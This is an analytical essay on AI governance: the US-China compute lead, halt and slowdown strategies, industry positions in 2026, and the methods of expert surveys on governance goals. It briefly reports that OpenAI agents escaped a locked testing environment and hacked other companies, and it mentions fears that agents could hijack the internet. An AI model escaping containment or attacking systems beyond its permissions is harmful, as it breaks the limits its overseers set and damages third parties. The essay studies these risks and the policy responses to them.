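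The shortage has given the United States a smaller lead than one might expect. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds an estimated two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release. The think tank IFP calculates from past trends that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. It estimates that Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

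Chinese labs appear to have gained most in software engineering. In February 2026, Anthropic traced about 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation campaigns. Roughly 13 million came from one company, MiniMax, which mainly sought coding ability. Coding ability also lets AI systems help build their successors, so chip controls may be least effective where the safety concern is greatest. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data reaching distillers by 90% to 99%, but it expects people to find ways around them.

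ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then giving up half of American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. After accounting for distillation, the United States would still be about three to five months ahead. Giving up three-quarters would leave it at most about three months ahead, and possibly with no lead.

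Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The current US lead over China is shorter than that, and would be only slightly longer than a year even without distillation. But slower American progress would give Chinese labs less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Even so, a slowdown that long would probably require tighter controls, an agreement with China, or acceptance that China might catch up.

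Companies could also keep developing models at full speed but release them to the public later. Chinese labs would then wait longer for new models to learn from, so the United States might not lose any of its lead. But a later release protects people only from dangers that begin with release, not from a model escaping during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

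Controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Amodei called for both coordination with China on safety and continued restrictions on its access to chips. The two are at least partly compatible, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents while the controls were in force. But a hotline requires far less of either country than a joint slowdown would.

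Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China can propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to accept. A country that is behind also has less to lose from such a deal. So controls could lead China to negotiate, if its leaders believe the United States wants a deal and not just a longer lead.

### Halting, racing or threatening sabotage

Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare four broader strategies that governments might adopt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, believes that building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction.

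In one scenario, countries build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They later use it to halt work on the most advanced systems until they have good reason to think it is safe to resume. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. A light-touch approach leaves development to companies, much as in 2025. Under a threat of sabotage, progress is slow because each country expects its rivals to attack any project that gets too far ahead.

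| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Here "lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The national project does well on misuse, because one government can keep dangerous models from terrorists, but badly on the other risks, because it involves an arms race, little time for alignment and a great concentration of power.

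The halt never has a worse rating than another course on any risk, so anyone who accepts the ratings should consider it the safest, however they weigh the risks. Arguments against it have to rest on other concerns, such as the benefits people would lose while waiting or the chance that countries would try to stop and fail. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to achieve and might have to last for decades. Their ratings are judgements, and people who think AI is easier to control would rate the other courses as safer.

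Building an off switch for AI development is easier to defend than halting development. Even people who expect never to use it could want governments to be able to stop a dangerous project in an emergency. The threat of sabotage is more delicate because it requires AI companies to have enough security to keep models from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments can't see what they are doing or interfere with it.

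### How positions moved in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei was still urging democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development in case this became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), calls for an international effort to develop these tools.

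The letter asked for something close to MIRI's off switch without committing anyone to use it, which helps explain how people with very different views of the risk could sign. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. Mowshowitz supported the letter because he thought it would be too late to start preparing once the need was obvious.

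Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July hacking incident had already forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI later paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and tightened its controls on research, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. These pauses show that a leading company can stop work when something goes wrong, but not that it would stop before an incident or for long enough to let a competitor overtake it.

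Amodei called for a general slowdown on 12 September because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democracies with their governments' help, and eventually coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same.

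The two companies easily matched each other on evaluators, who cost them little. An agreement to slow down would be much harder, because either company could gain customers and investors by breaking it. It might also violate competition law, which is one reason Amodei wanted governments involved.

Trump rejected the proposal within days. According to *Dario Is Right*, a post on a personal blog (Grech, 2026), he said pacing would give China an advantage and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that a long slowdown by the United States alone would give China an advantage, but a modest slowdown probably would not.

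Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent without demanding that others do the same, according to The Indian Express. But some of the harm from a company's mistakes falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents harmed other companies.

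Other critics thought Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limits, though it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea. Speaking to The Indian Express, the AI researcher David Krueger objected that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

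By November, the companies were discussing how to measure a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Under his proposal, leading labs would agree not to go past a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough.

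A common measure would make it easier to tell whether anyone was breaking an agreement. But Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* notes that Pachocki named no initial limit, and that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity score. A limit on perplexity could therefore become outdated even if every company respected it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that he attributed the delay to a need for better safeguards rather than any incident. Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The delay is more of a test than OpenAI's pauses because no emergency forced it. But it is short, and Anthropic could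 afford it more easily than most companies because it had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale earlier that month.

Amodei still opposed a complete halt, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He asked instead for a law that would set speed limits, including one to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Anthropic's own delay was due to end in January, but Amodei said he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on security by then.

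## The Rethink Priorities survey of 2022

Muehlhauser relied on private conversations as evidence that well-informed people disagreed about whether to slow AI down, preserve a national lead or tighten safety rules. In October and November 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of Rethink Priorities surveyed specialists in writing about intermediate goals so that they could count the answers.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey. In July 2021 it had recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for AI governance research, which it thought might inform its own grantmaking. It later recommended another $2,728,319 over two years to expand that research. Neither announcement mentions the survey, so its cost is unclear.

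### The sample and the questions

Aird and Räuker invited 229 specialists, and 107 (47%) responded. If Clarke's guess of about 60 longtermist AI governance researchers was roughly right, many invitations must have gone to people in other roles, such as funders and policy staff, or to people who only partly shared longtermists' concerns.

The survey covered five things:

- the respondent's theory of victory;
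- how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals;
- any other intermediate goals they would suggest;
- how high they thought the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was;
- when they expected transformative AI to arrive.

Asking for all five made it possible to compare people's goals with their other beliefs and see, for instance, whether those who expected transformative AI soon preferred different goals. But dividing 107 people into four equal groups would leave only about 27 in each, so a few unusual answers could noticeably change a group's average.

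### What a question about funding measures

*Slowing AI*, a reading list, quotes part of one of the 53 goals, which it describes as moving publication norms toward "don't always publish everything right away". Respondents could dislike the idea of funding this goal for very different reasons. The reasons in the table are invented, and nothing in it reports what respondents thought.

| What the respondent believes | What they doubt | What a funder who agreed should do |
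|---|---|---|
| Delays would stop safety researchers from learning about dangers in time | That the goal would help | Avoid the goal and warn other funders |
| Delays would hold back dangerous methods by only a few days | That the goal matters much | Spend the money elsewhere |
| Researchers who compete for credit would ignore the norm | That anyone can achieve the goal | Wait for a better plan |
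| Companies already delay publication to protect their business | That more money would change anything | Leave the goal to others |

All four people might give the same low rating, although only one thinks the goal would do harm. A single funding rating combines doubts about whether a goal would help or harm with doubts about whether it can be achieved, which Open Philanthropy had kept separate. A high rating is easier to interpret, because someone who wants more money for a goal usually thinks it would help, is achievable and needs the money. Even then, someone might support the funding mainly because it would train promising researchers.

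A rating can also fail to show a respondent's own uncertainty. Respondents may feel indifferent about funding a goal because they expect it to do almost nothing, or because they see equal chances of great good and great harm. Research into whether the goal would help could be very useful to a funder if most neutral respondents saw a chance of great good or harm, but it would waste money if most expected almost no effect.

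Asking about funding was still reasonable because a funder commissioned the survey, and funders have to decide how to spend additional money. It also kept the survey shorter. Separate questions about benefit, importance, achievability and extra money would have required 212 ratings from each person instead of 53, and fewer than 107 people might have finished.

### Which results are public

Rethink Priorities announced the survey on 17 March 2023 in a forum post that gives the number of responses, the questions and the definition of an intermediate goal. The findings are in a separate report in a shared online folder. Readers initially had to request access, and Aird said he had approved every request, generally within a day. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link. He said his sense of the risks and benefits had changed and the folder had apparently reached its limit on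 the number of people with individual access.

Rethink Priorities still expects readers to follow a policy on sharing information from the report, so anyone who wants to pass on a rating from the folder needs to read the policy first. When someone asked why the post didn't include the findings, Rethink Priorities referred them to the report's explanation.

The public announcement does not include any goal's rating, the scale respondents used, their estimates of existential risk, their forecasts for transformative AI or the plans they favoured. It therefore cannot support claims such as "most experts in the survey supported licensing" or "a third thought export controls harmful".

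Other public writing about the survey adds little. When Muehlhauser published his twelve policy ideas a month later, he recommended the survey in a footnote but didn't quote any of its results. He also didn't say whether the survey was the basis for his remark that experts were on both sides of each idea.

Oliver Guest, a colleague of Aird and Räuker, wrote in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) that many of the measures that excited people in the survey seem hard to implement quickly. He was discussing moments when concern about AI becomes so strong that drastic measures become possible. Such a moment might come only when AI systems are already very powerful, which could leave little time before a catastrophe. If so, people would have to prepare the slow measures before most officials wanted them. Guest did not name the measures, though, and the judgement that they would be slow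 appears to be his own.

The forum event "Insights from an expert survey about intermediate goals in AI governance" was a talk by Räuker about this survey, so it does not independently confirm the results. Its notice appeared on the same day as Rethink Priorities' announcement. The organisers planned for the talk to last about half an hour, including questions, and did not broadcast it.

The list of goals has been useful apart from the ratings. Aird knew of two training programmes that had put the report on their reading lists, and he saw it as an introduction to AI strategy for people who already knew the basics. One reader who was exploring the field commented on Rethink Priorities' post that the list had shown them how many kinds of work there were to do.

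### How an average can hide disagreement

Anyone who reads the ratings should look beyond the averages. As an example, a survey might ask 100 people to rate funding for a goal from −2 to +2, with negative numbers meaning that they expect it to do harm. The figures below are invented, and Aird and Räuker may have used a different scale.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| People answering +2 | 0 | 50 |
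| People answering +1 | 60 | 0 |
| People answering 0 | 40 | 10 |
| People answering −1 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Share who expect harm | 0% | 40% |

Goals A and B both average 0.6, even though 40% of people think Goal B would do harm and nobody thinks Goal A would. The median, or middle answer, doesn't show this difference either. For Goal B it is 1, the midpoint between the two middle answers, 0 and +2. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary, shows the difference, as does counting the people who expect harm. GovAI's *New Survey*, a summary of a different expert survey, gives both average ratings and the shares of people who agreed.

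A goal can also have a positive average rating but a negative expected value. Averaging treats an answer of +2 as twice as good as +1, and as enough to cancel two answers of −1. Goal B's average rating is positive, but suppose its 50 supporters each expect two units of benefit, while its 40 opponents each expect five units of harm and chose −1 only because they were cautious with the scale. A funder who gave everyone's view equal weight would then calculate an expected value of (50 × 2 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1 unit.

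A funder could reasonably support Goal A based on the ratings alone, at least if it cleared the funding bar. For Goal B, the sensible next step would be to ask the 40 opponents how they think it would cause harm. If most of them fear the same thing, such as a race between governments, researchers can study that risk or look for a version of the goal that avoids it.

### The people who did not answer

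Aird and Räuker invited 229 people, and more than half of them (122) did not respond. Suppose that 30% of the 107 respondents, or 32 people, had called some goal harmful (this figure is also invented). The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 14% (32/229), if none of the other 122 agreed, to 67% (154/229), if all of them did.

Both extremes are unlikely. If between 20% and 40% of the 122 thought the goal harmful, the share among all 229 would be between about 25% and 35%. This much narrower range comes from assuming that the two groups were fairly similar, not from the data.

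Without some assumption about the people who did not respond, the survey also could not prove that most of the invited specialists supported any particular goal. Even if all 107 respondents had favoured a goal, they would have been only 47% of the people invited.

It is hard to guess in which direction the missing answers would have changed the results. Busy officials may have had no time for 53 ratings, and they may be more aware of how policies fail. People who thought the exercise premature may have ignored the invitation. But someone who strongly opposed a popular goal had a good reason to respond.

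### Many respondents, fewer independent opinions

Even a perfect response rate would not have produced 229 independent opinions, because the specialists belonged largely to one intellectual network. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is about as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 107 respondents and a correlation of only 0.1, an invented but modest figure, this comes to about nine. A hundred more people from the same network would raise it only to about 9.6.

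If people who share a moral outlook and much of their reading still disagree about a goal, the cause is less likely to be different values and more likely to be difficulty in predicting the effects of pursuing it. The survey's design therefore makes it better at finding disputed goals than at proving that a popular goal is good.

The sample probably also left out some critics, because people who consider longtermism misguided have less reason to become knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance and so were less likely to be invited. Many respondents presumably worked on some of the 53 goals themselves. They may have known those goals best, but they also had an interest in seeing them funded.

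Other methods can reduce some of these problems. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round "Policy Delphi" on the future of AI governance with European policymakers, researchers and staff of non-governmental organisations. Participants in a Delphi study typically answer again after seeing a summary of what the others said, so organisers can find out whether people still disagree once they know each other's reasons. But a Delphi study takes more of each participant's time, which would be a serious obstacle with 53 goals.

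### The objection to polling

A commenter on an AI safety forum objected in principle to using a survey to find out which intermediate goals are valuable. The commenter thought researchers should instead reason carefully back from an end such as humanity surviving AI. They should look for ways each idea could fail, identify the main barriers and gather thorough information about the available options. The aim would be to discover valuable goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. The commenter accepted that surveys can create common knowledge, in which people know what others think and know that others know it too, but considered this a separate purpose.

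The objection is right that a goal's popularity is not an argument for it, and that ratings of a fixed list cannot produce a goal missing from the list. Aird and Räuker partly allowed for this by also asking respondents for further goals and for their theories of victory. But someone filling in a long questionnaire is unlikely to develop a new strategy carefully.

Rethink Priorities also had a more modest aim than critics making this objection assume. It hoped the results would show people a wider range of options and help them decide which to assess further. A survey can do that even if every final judgement depends on careful reasoning. It can also show where that reasoning has failed to persuade people, and so which steps supporters of the argument need to defend.

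Common knowledge is also more useful than the commenter implies, because it can help funders avoid the unilateralist's curse. If a funder thought a goal was uncontroversial and then learned that 40% of specialists expected it to do harm, they would have a strong reason to pause. But results have to be easy to find and quote before they can become common knowledge, and a published table would be better for this than a report in a shared folder with its own sharing policy.

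### Results from before ChatGPT

Aird noted that the survey took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that ChatGPT and later events had greatly changed the work to be done in AI governance, for example by making policymakers more open to new proposals. He expected readers in 2023 to notice some odd omissions but still considered the report a good overview.

The respondents' judgements about political feasibility probably went out of date faster than their judgements about whether a goal would help or harm. In October 2022, a respondent might have opposed funding for work on licensing AI developers because no legislature seemed interested, then supported it six months later without changing their mind about whether licensing would reduce risk. A single question about funding doesn't separate these judgements, so it is hard to tell which old answers still hold.

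In *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (Aird, 2023), a June 2023 update, Aird wrote that public and government concern had grown more than expected, and that major domestic policies that would reduce large-scale risks now seemed more achievable. He thought his team at Rethink Priorities should shift some of its attention from AI companies to domestic regulation and governments.

Aird had said that Rethink Priorities would "perhaps" run a follow-up survey in a year or two, but it does not appear to have done so. A May 2024 copy of its *Publications* lists no second survey by Räuker, though this is weak evidence because somebody else could have run one. In the June update, Aird wanted the team to do less work on strategic clarity, at least for the coming months, because there were many chances to influence decisions and strategic research was going out of date more quickly. The changes that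 made a new survey desirable also gave the team more urgent work.

Rethink Priorities later commissioned *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, in which Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organisations to find neglected projects where more money or staff would most reduce risk. The review gives one author's views, so it cannot show whether specialists have changed their minds about the 53 goals since 2022.

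## What other expert surveys agree and disagree on

About six months after Rethink Priorities ran its survey, GovAI asked specialists about 50 things that AI companies could do to reduce risk, and found very little opposition to any of them. But when AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether AI should develop faster or slower, they split almost evenly. Experts may agree about practical steps and disagree about larger goals, or this pattern may only be a result of the questions asked.

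### Fifty practices for AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists in AI safety and governance, conducted between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of the 92 people invited, 51 (55%) responded, including 25 from leading AI companies, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Respondents rated statements that "AGI labs", meaning companies trying to build AGI or doing similar research, should adopt particular practices. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know".

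On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% agreement: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting how models are used for safety reasons, monitoring released systems, reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses.

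The table shows the average ratings of the five least popular practices and of a more popular one on which company staff and others seemed to differ.

| Practice | Everyone | Company staff | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell other AI companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 | 0.7 | academia 0.8, civil society 0.0 |
| Avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
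| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before release | 0.7 | 1.2 | academia 0.3, civil society 0.2 |
| Tell people whom a model will harm before releasing it | 0.9 | 0.8 | academia 0.8, civil society 1.3 |
| Tell the government before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 | 0.5 | academia 1.5, civil society 1.0 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

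Even the least popular practices had positive average scores. Telling other companies was the only practice without majority support; 42% agreed, 13% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Avoiding big jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

Company staff seemed keener than others to let rivals examine their models and less keen to tell the government about them or to pause. That would make sense if they trusted other developers more than officials, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Across all 50 practices, company staff gave a higher average rating (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). Schuett and colleagues found these overall differences significant, but their test treated each person's 45 or so answers as if they came from 45 different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

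At least three respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey (Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dafoe) had already written about how hard it was to tell which goals would help. Two years before the survey, Muehlhauser had found "very little consensus" about goals among his colleagues. All three agreed to be listed as participants, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how they responded. The average respondent, however, disagreed with only about two of the statements they rated.

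### What agreement with a practice leaves open

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. As with the Rethink Priorities ratings, someone could disagree with a practice because it seemed harmful, useless or unworkable. The survey therefore measures whether specialists endorse a practice, which is related to whether the practice helps or harms but is not the same.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording increased agreement. They considered this a strength, because people could work out the details of popular practices later. But people often disagree about the details. A company that thinks no current model justifies a pause and a critic who thinks the company should have paused last year can both agree that it should pause if it finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. "Appropriate" safety restrictions and "adequate" measures against espionage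 are similarly hard to object to.

Reviewing research before publication, which 98% supported, resembles the Rethink Priorities goal of not always publishing everything right away. But a company could review every paper and still publish them all immediately after review. Someone who thinks publishing less would slow safety research could support review but oppose the goal.

The specialists also had little time to think about side effects. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. The 21 people at a workshop on the same subject said more about the difficulties. They mentioned competition law, the fear that a less responsible developer would get ahead, and the risk that lawyers would use a company's own safety findings against it in court. These are mostly obstacles to adopting good practices rather than reasons to think the practices are harmful, but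 they show how much a rating can leave out.

### Faster or slower

AI Impacts has asked a question that bears much more directly on whether a goal helps or harms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey asked some of them which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. According to a forum summary, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 675 researchers answered this question.

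| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

This result supports several conflicting summaries. The most common single answer was "somewhat slower", but more people wanted AI to go faster (38.4%) than slower (34.7%), although a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The median answer was "current speed". No majority favoured going faster, going slower or keeping the current speed.

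The researchers were told to assume that all projects change speed equally. This removes one of the main arguments against slowing down, that careful developers would fall behind careless ones, yet the researchers were still divided. The assumption also makes the result hard to apply to real policies, since a law or a voluntary pause almost never affects everyone equally. A researcher who preferred a slower pace under this assumption might still oppose a slowdown by the United States alone.

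Each person chose one pace, so the answers don't show how sure anyone was. Grace and colleagues handled this better when they asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Although 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. A typical respondent was therefore unsure whether the effects of advanced AI would be good or bad.

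The same format would work well for governance goals. For instance, respondents could divide 100% probability among five possible effects of a licensing law: great harm, some harm, little effect, some benefit and great benefit. Their answers would show the uncertainty that a single funding rating, like the one Rethink Priorities used, can hide.

### Whether opinions about pace have changed

AI Impacts asked about pace again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% wanted slower progress. Portfolio does not account for the remaining 3%. The overall share wanting slower progress had not grown, but the share choosing "much slower" rose from about 5% to 9%, so the share choosing "somewhat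 slower" must have fallen to about 25%.

This is surprising because the same researchers' estimates of the danger seemed to rise sharply. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10%. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed, and a two-point rise would not necessarily lead many people to want a slower pace.

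Only about 10% of the people contacted for the 2024 survey responded, and Grace's team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake. The team thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies were publishing less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The data were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026, when AI agents attacked other companies' systems and Amodei called for a slowdown.

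Two recent reports suggest more support for slowing down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, run from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. The two figures may be consistent, because the second also includes researchers who want development to stop.

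These figures can't be combined with the AI Impacts results to show a trend. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, and someone could want to slow only the most advanced systems. Even if the sample of 103 people were random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so 40% would not be clearly different from the 34% in the 2024 survey. Of the Cybernews respondents, 48.5% also expected AI to have a fairly or very good effect on humanity in the long run. As in the AI Impacts surveys, many researchers seem to think that AI will probably do good but could also do enormous harm.

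### Whether a measure reduces a particular risk

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked about effects more directly than Schuett and colleagues had. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, they surveyed 76 specialists in subjects including AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. The specialists judged whether 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as energy, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful discrimination.

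The table covers the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out as priorities. For each of the four risks, a different share of experts agreed that a given measure would effectively reduce it, and the table gives the lowest and highest of these shares.

| Measure | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
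| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how companies test models | 63–83% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Internal oversight, such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| "Red lines", set by outsiders, that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and outputs | 51–84% |

Support was again broad, though further from unanimous than in the GovAI survey. For each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of the specialists also thought it was technically feasible. But agreement that a measure would reduce one risk does not show that it would do good overall. An expert on biological weapons might correctly judge that an immediate halt would reduce the danger from those weapons, without considering whether it would help a less careful developer catch up.

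Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required the measures, that companies carried them out well and that competent regulators supervised them. These assumptions exclude most of the ways safety standards can backfire, such as weak audits that give false reassurance or companies that capture their regulators. They help show whether a measure could work at its best, but the results may be too optimistic for a legislator writing a law for an understaffed agency.

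Specialists appeared less united when they had to choose among the measures. Uuk and colleagues asked them to pick their preferred combinations of up to ten measures, and report that incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release stood out, each selected by more than 40% of specialists. That threshold is only slightly above the roughly 37% that each measure would have received if everyone had picked ten of the 27 at random. People can agree that nearly every measure would help and still disagree about what to do first, which is what a funder or legislator usually has to decide.

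Three of the six researchers who wrote the paper worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. That doesn't invalidate the answers. Industry staff also made up only 7.9% of the sample, so few respondents would have to carry out the measures.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a larger survey, a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They rated 24 risks rather than policies. The experts judged that if people carried on as usual, 18 of the risks would each have more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. They judged that only five would remain above that level if people took practical steps to reduce the risks.

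The experts expected these steps together to help a great deal. The study doesn't show which steps would account for the improvement, or whether any would make something worse. One of the five risks that stayed above 10% was the centralisation of power, which strict rules could increase if only a few large companies could comply with them.

The experts in the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey also made forecasts, and very few expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. This is weak evidence about whether stronger regulation would help. Someone who expects regulators to fall behind could want to give them far more money and staff, or could oppose giving them new powers because regulators would probably use those powers badly.

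### When researchers can explain how a remedy might backfire

Interviews give experts the most freedom to say that a measure would do harm. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that take over AI development. Twenty named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They often worried that power would become concentrated, or that progress would accelerate in secret inside companies.

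The researchers agreed about the danger but disagreed about which governance mechanisms were appropriate, and some explained why certain measures might turn out worse than the problem they were meant to solve. Respondents could not have clearly expressed judgements about whether a measure helps or harms on Schuett and colleagues' scale. Academics were also more sceptical than researchers at leading AI companies that progress might become explosively fast. Someone who doubts that it will has less reason to accept the side effects of a drastic measure.

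Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common any opinion is among AI researchers. An interviewer can also draw out objections that people would not otherwise have considered important, and Krueger has publicly called for an indefinite moratorium on the most advanced AI development. But the interviews show that some specialists have detailed objections to particular measures, so agreement in other surveys does not mean that nobody thinks those measures could backfire.

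The table compares how well each of these methods could reveal a belief that something would do harm.

| Source | People who answered | What they judged | Result | How they could express a belief in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | Whether companies should adopt 50 practices | Broad agreement | By disagreeing, but without giving a reason |
| Grace and colleagues | 675 on pace | Which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic | Almost even split | By preferring a different pace |
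| Uuk and colleagues | 76 | Whether 27 measures would reduce four risks | Agreement on most priority measures | Mainly in written comments |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | How serious 24 risks are, with and without practical steps | Far fewer severe risks with the steps | Not separately for each step |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | How to respond to AI that develops AI | Disagreement about remedies | In their own words |

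### Why practices attract more agreement than goals

One possible explanation is that people consider fewer side effects when asked whether a laboratory should do something than when asked whether the world would be better. Someone who reads that companies should audit their models naturally thinks about the models and what an auditor might find, while deciding whether faster AI progress would be good for humanity also requires thinking about wars, diseases, economic growth and rival countries.

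The GovAI results give this some support. Most of the least popular practices had side effects that are easy to see from the statement. Telling competitors about a new model could break competition law or encourage them to hurry, and telling a government could attract the kind of interest that Karnofsky feared. Practices that mainly affect the company itself, such as testing its models for dangerous capabilities, were much more popular. But the pattern has exceptions. Tight information security could make it easier to hide a dangerous advance, yet the statement that companies should eventually match the security of intelligence agencies averaged a fairly high 1.4.

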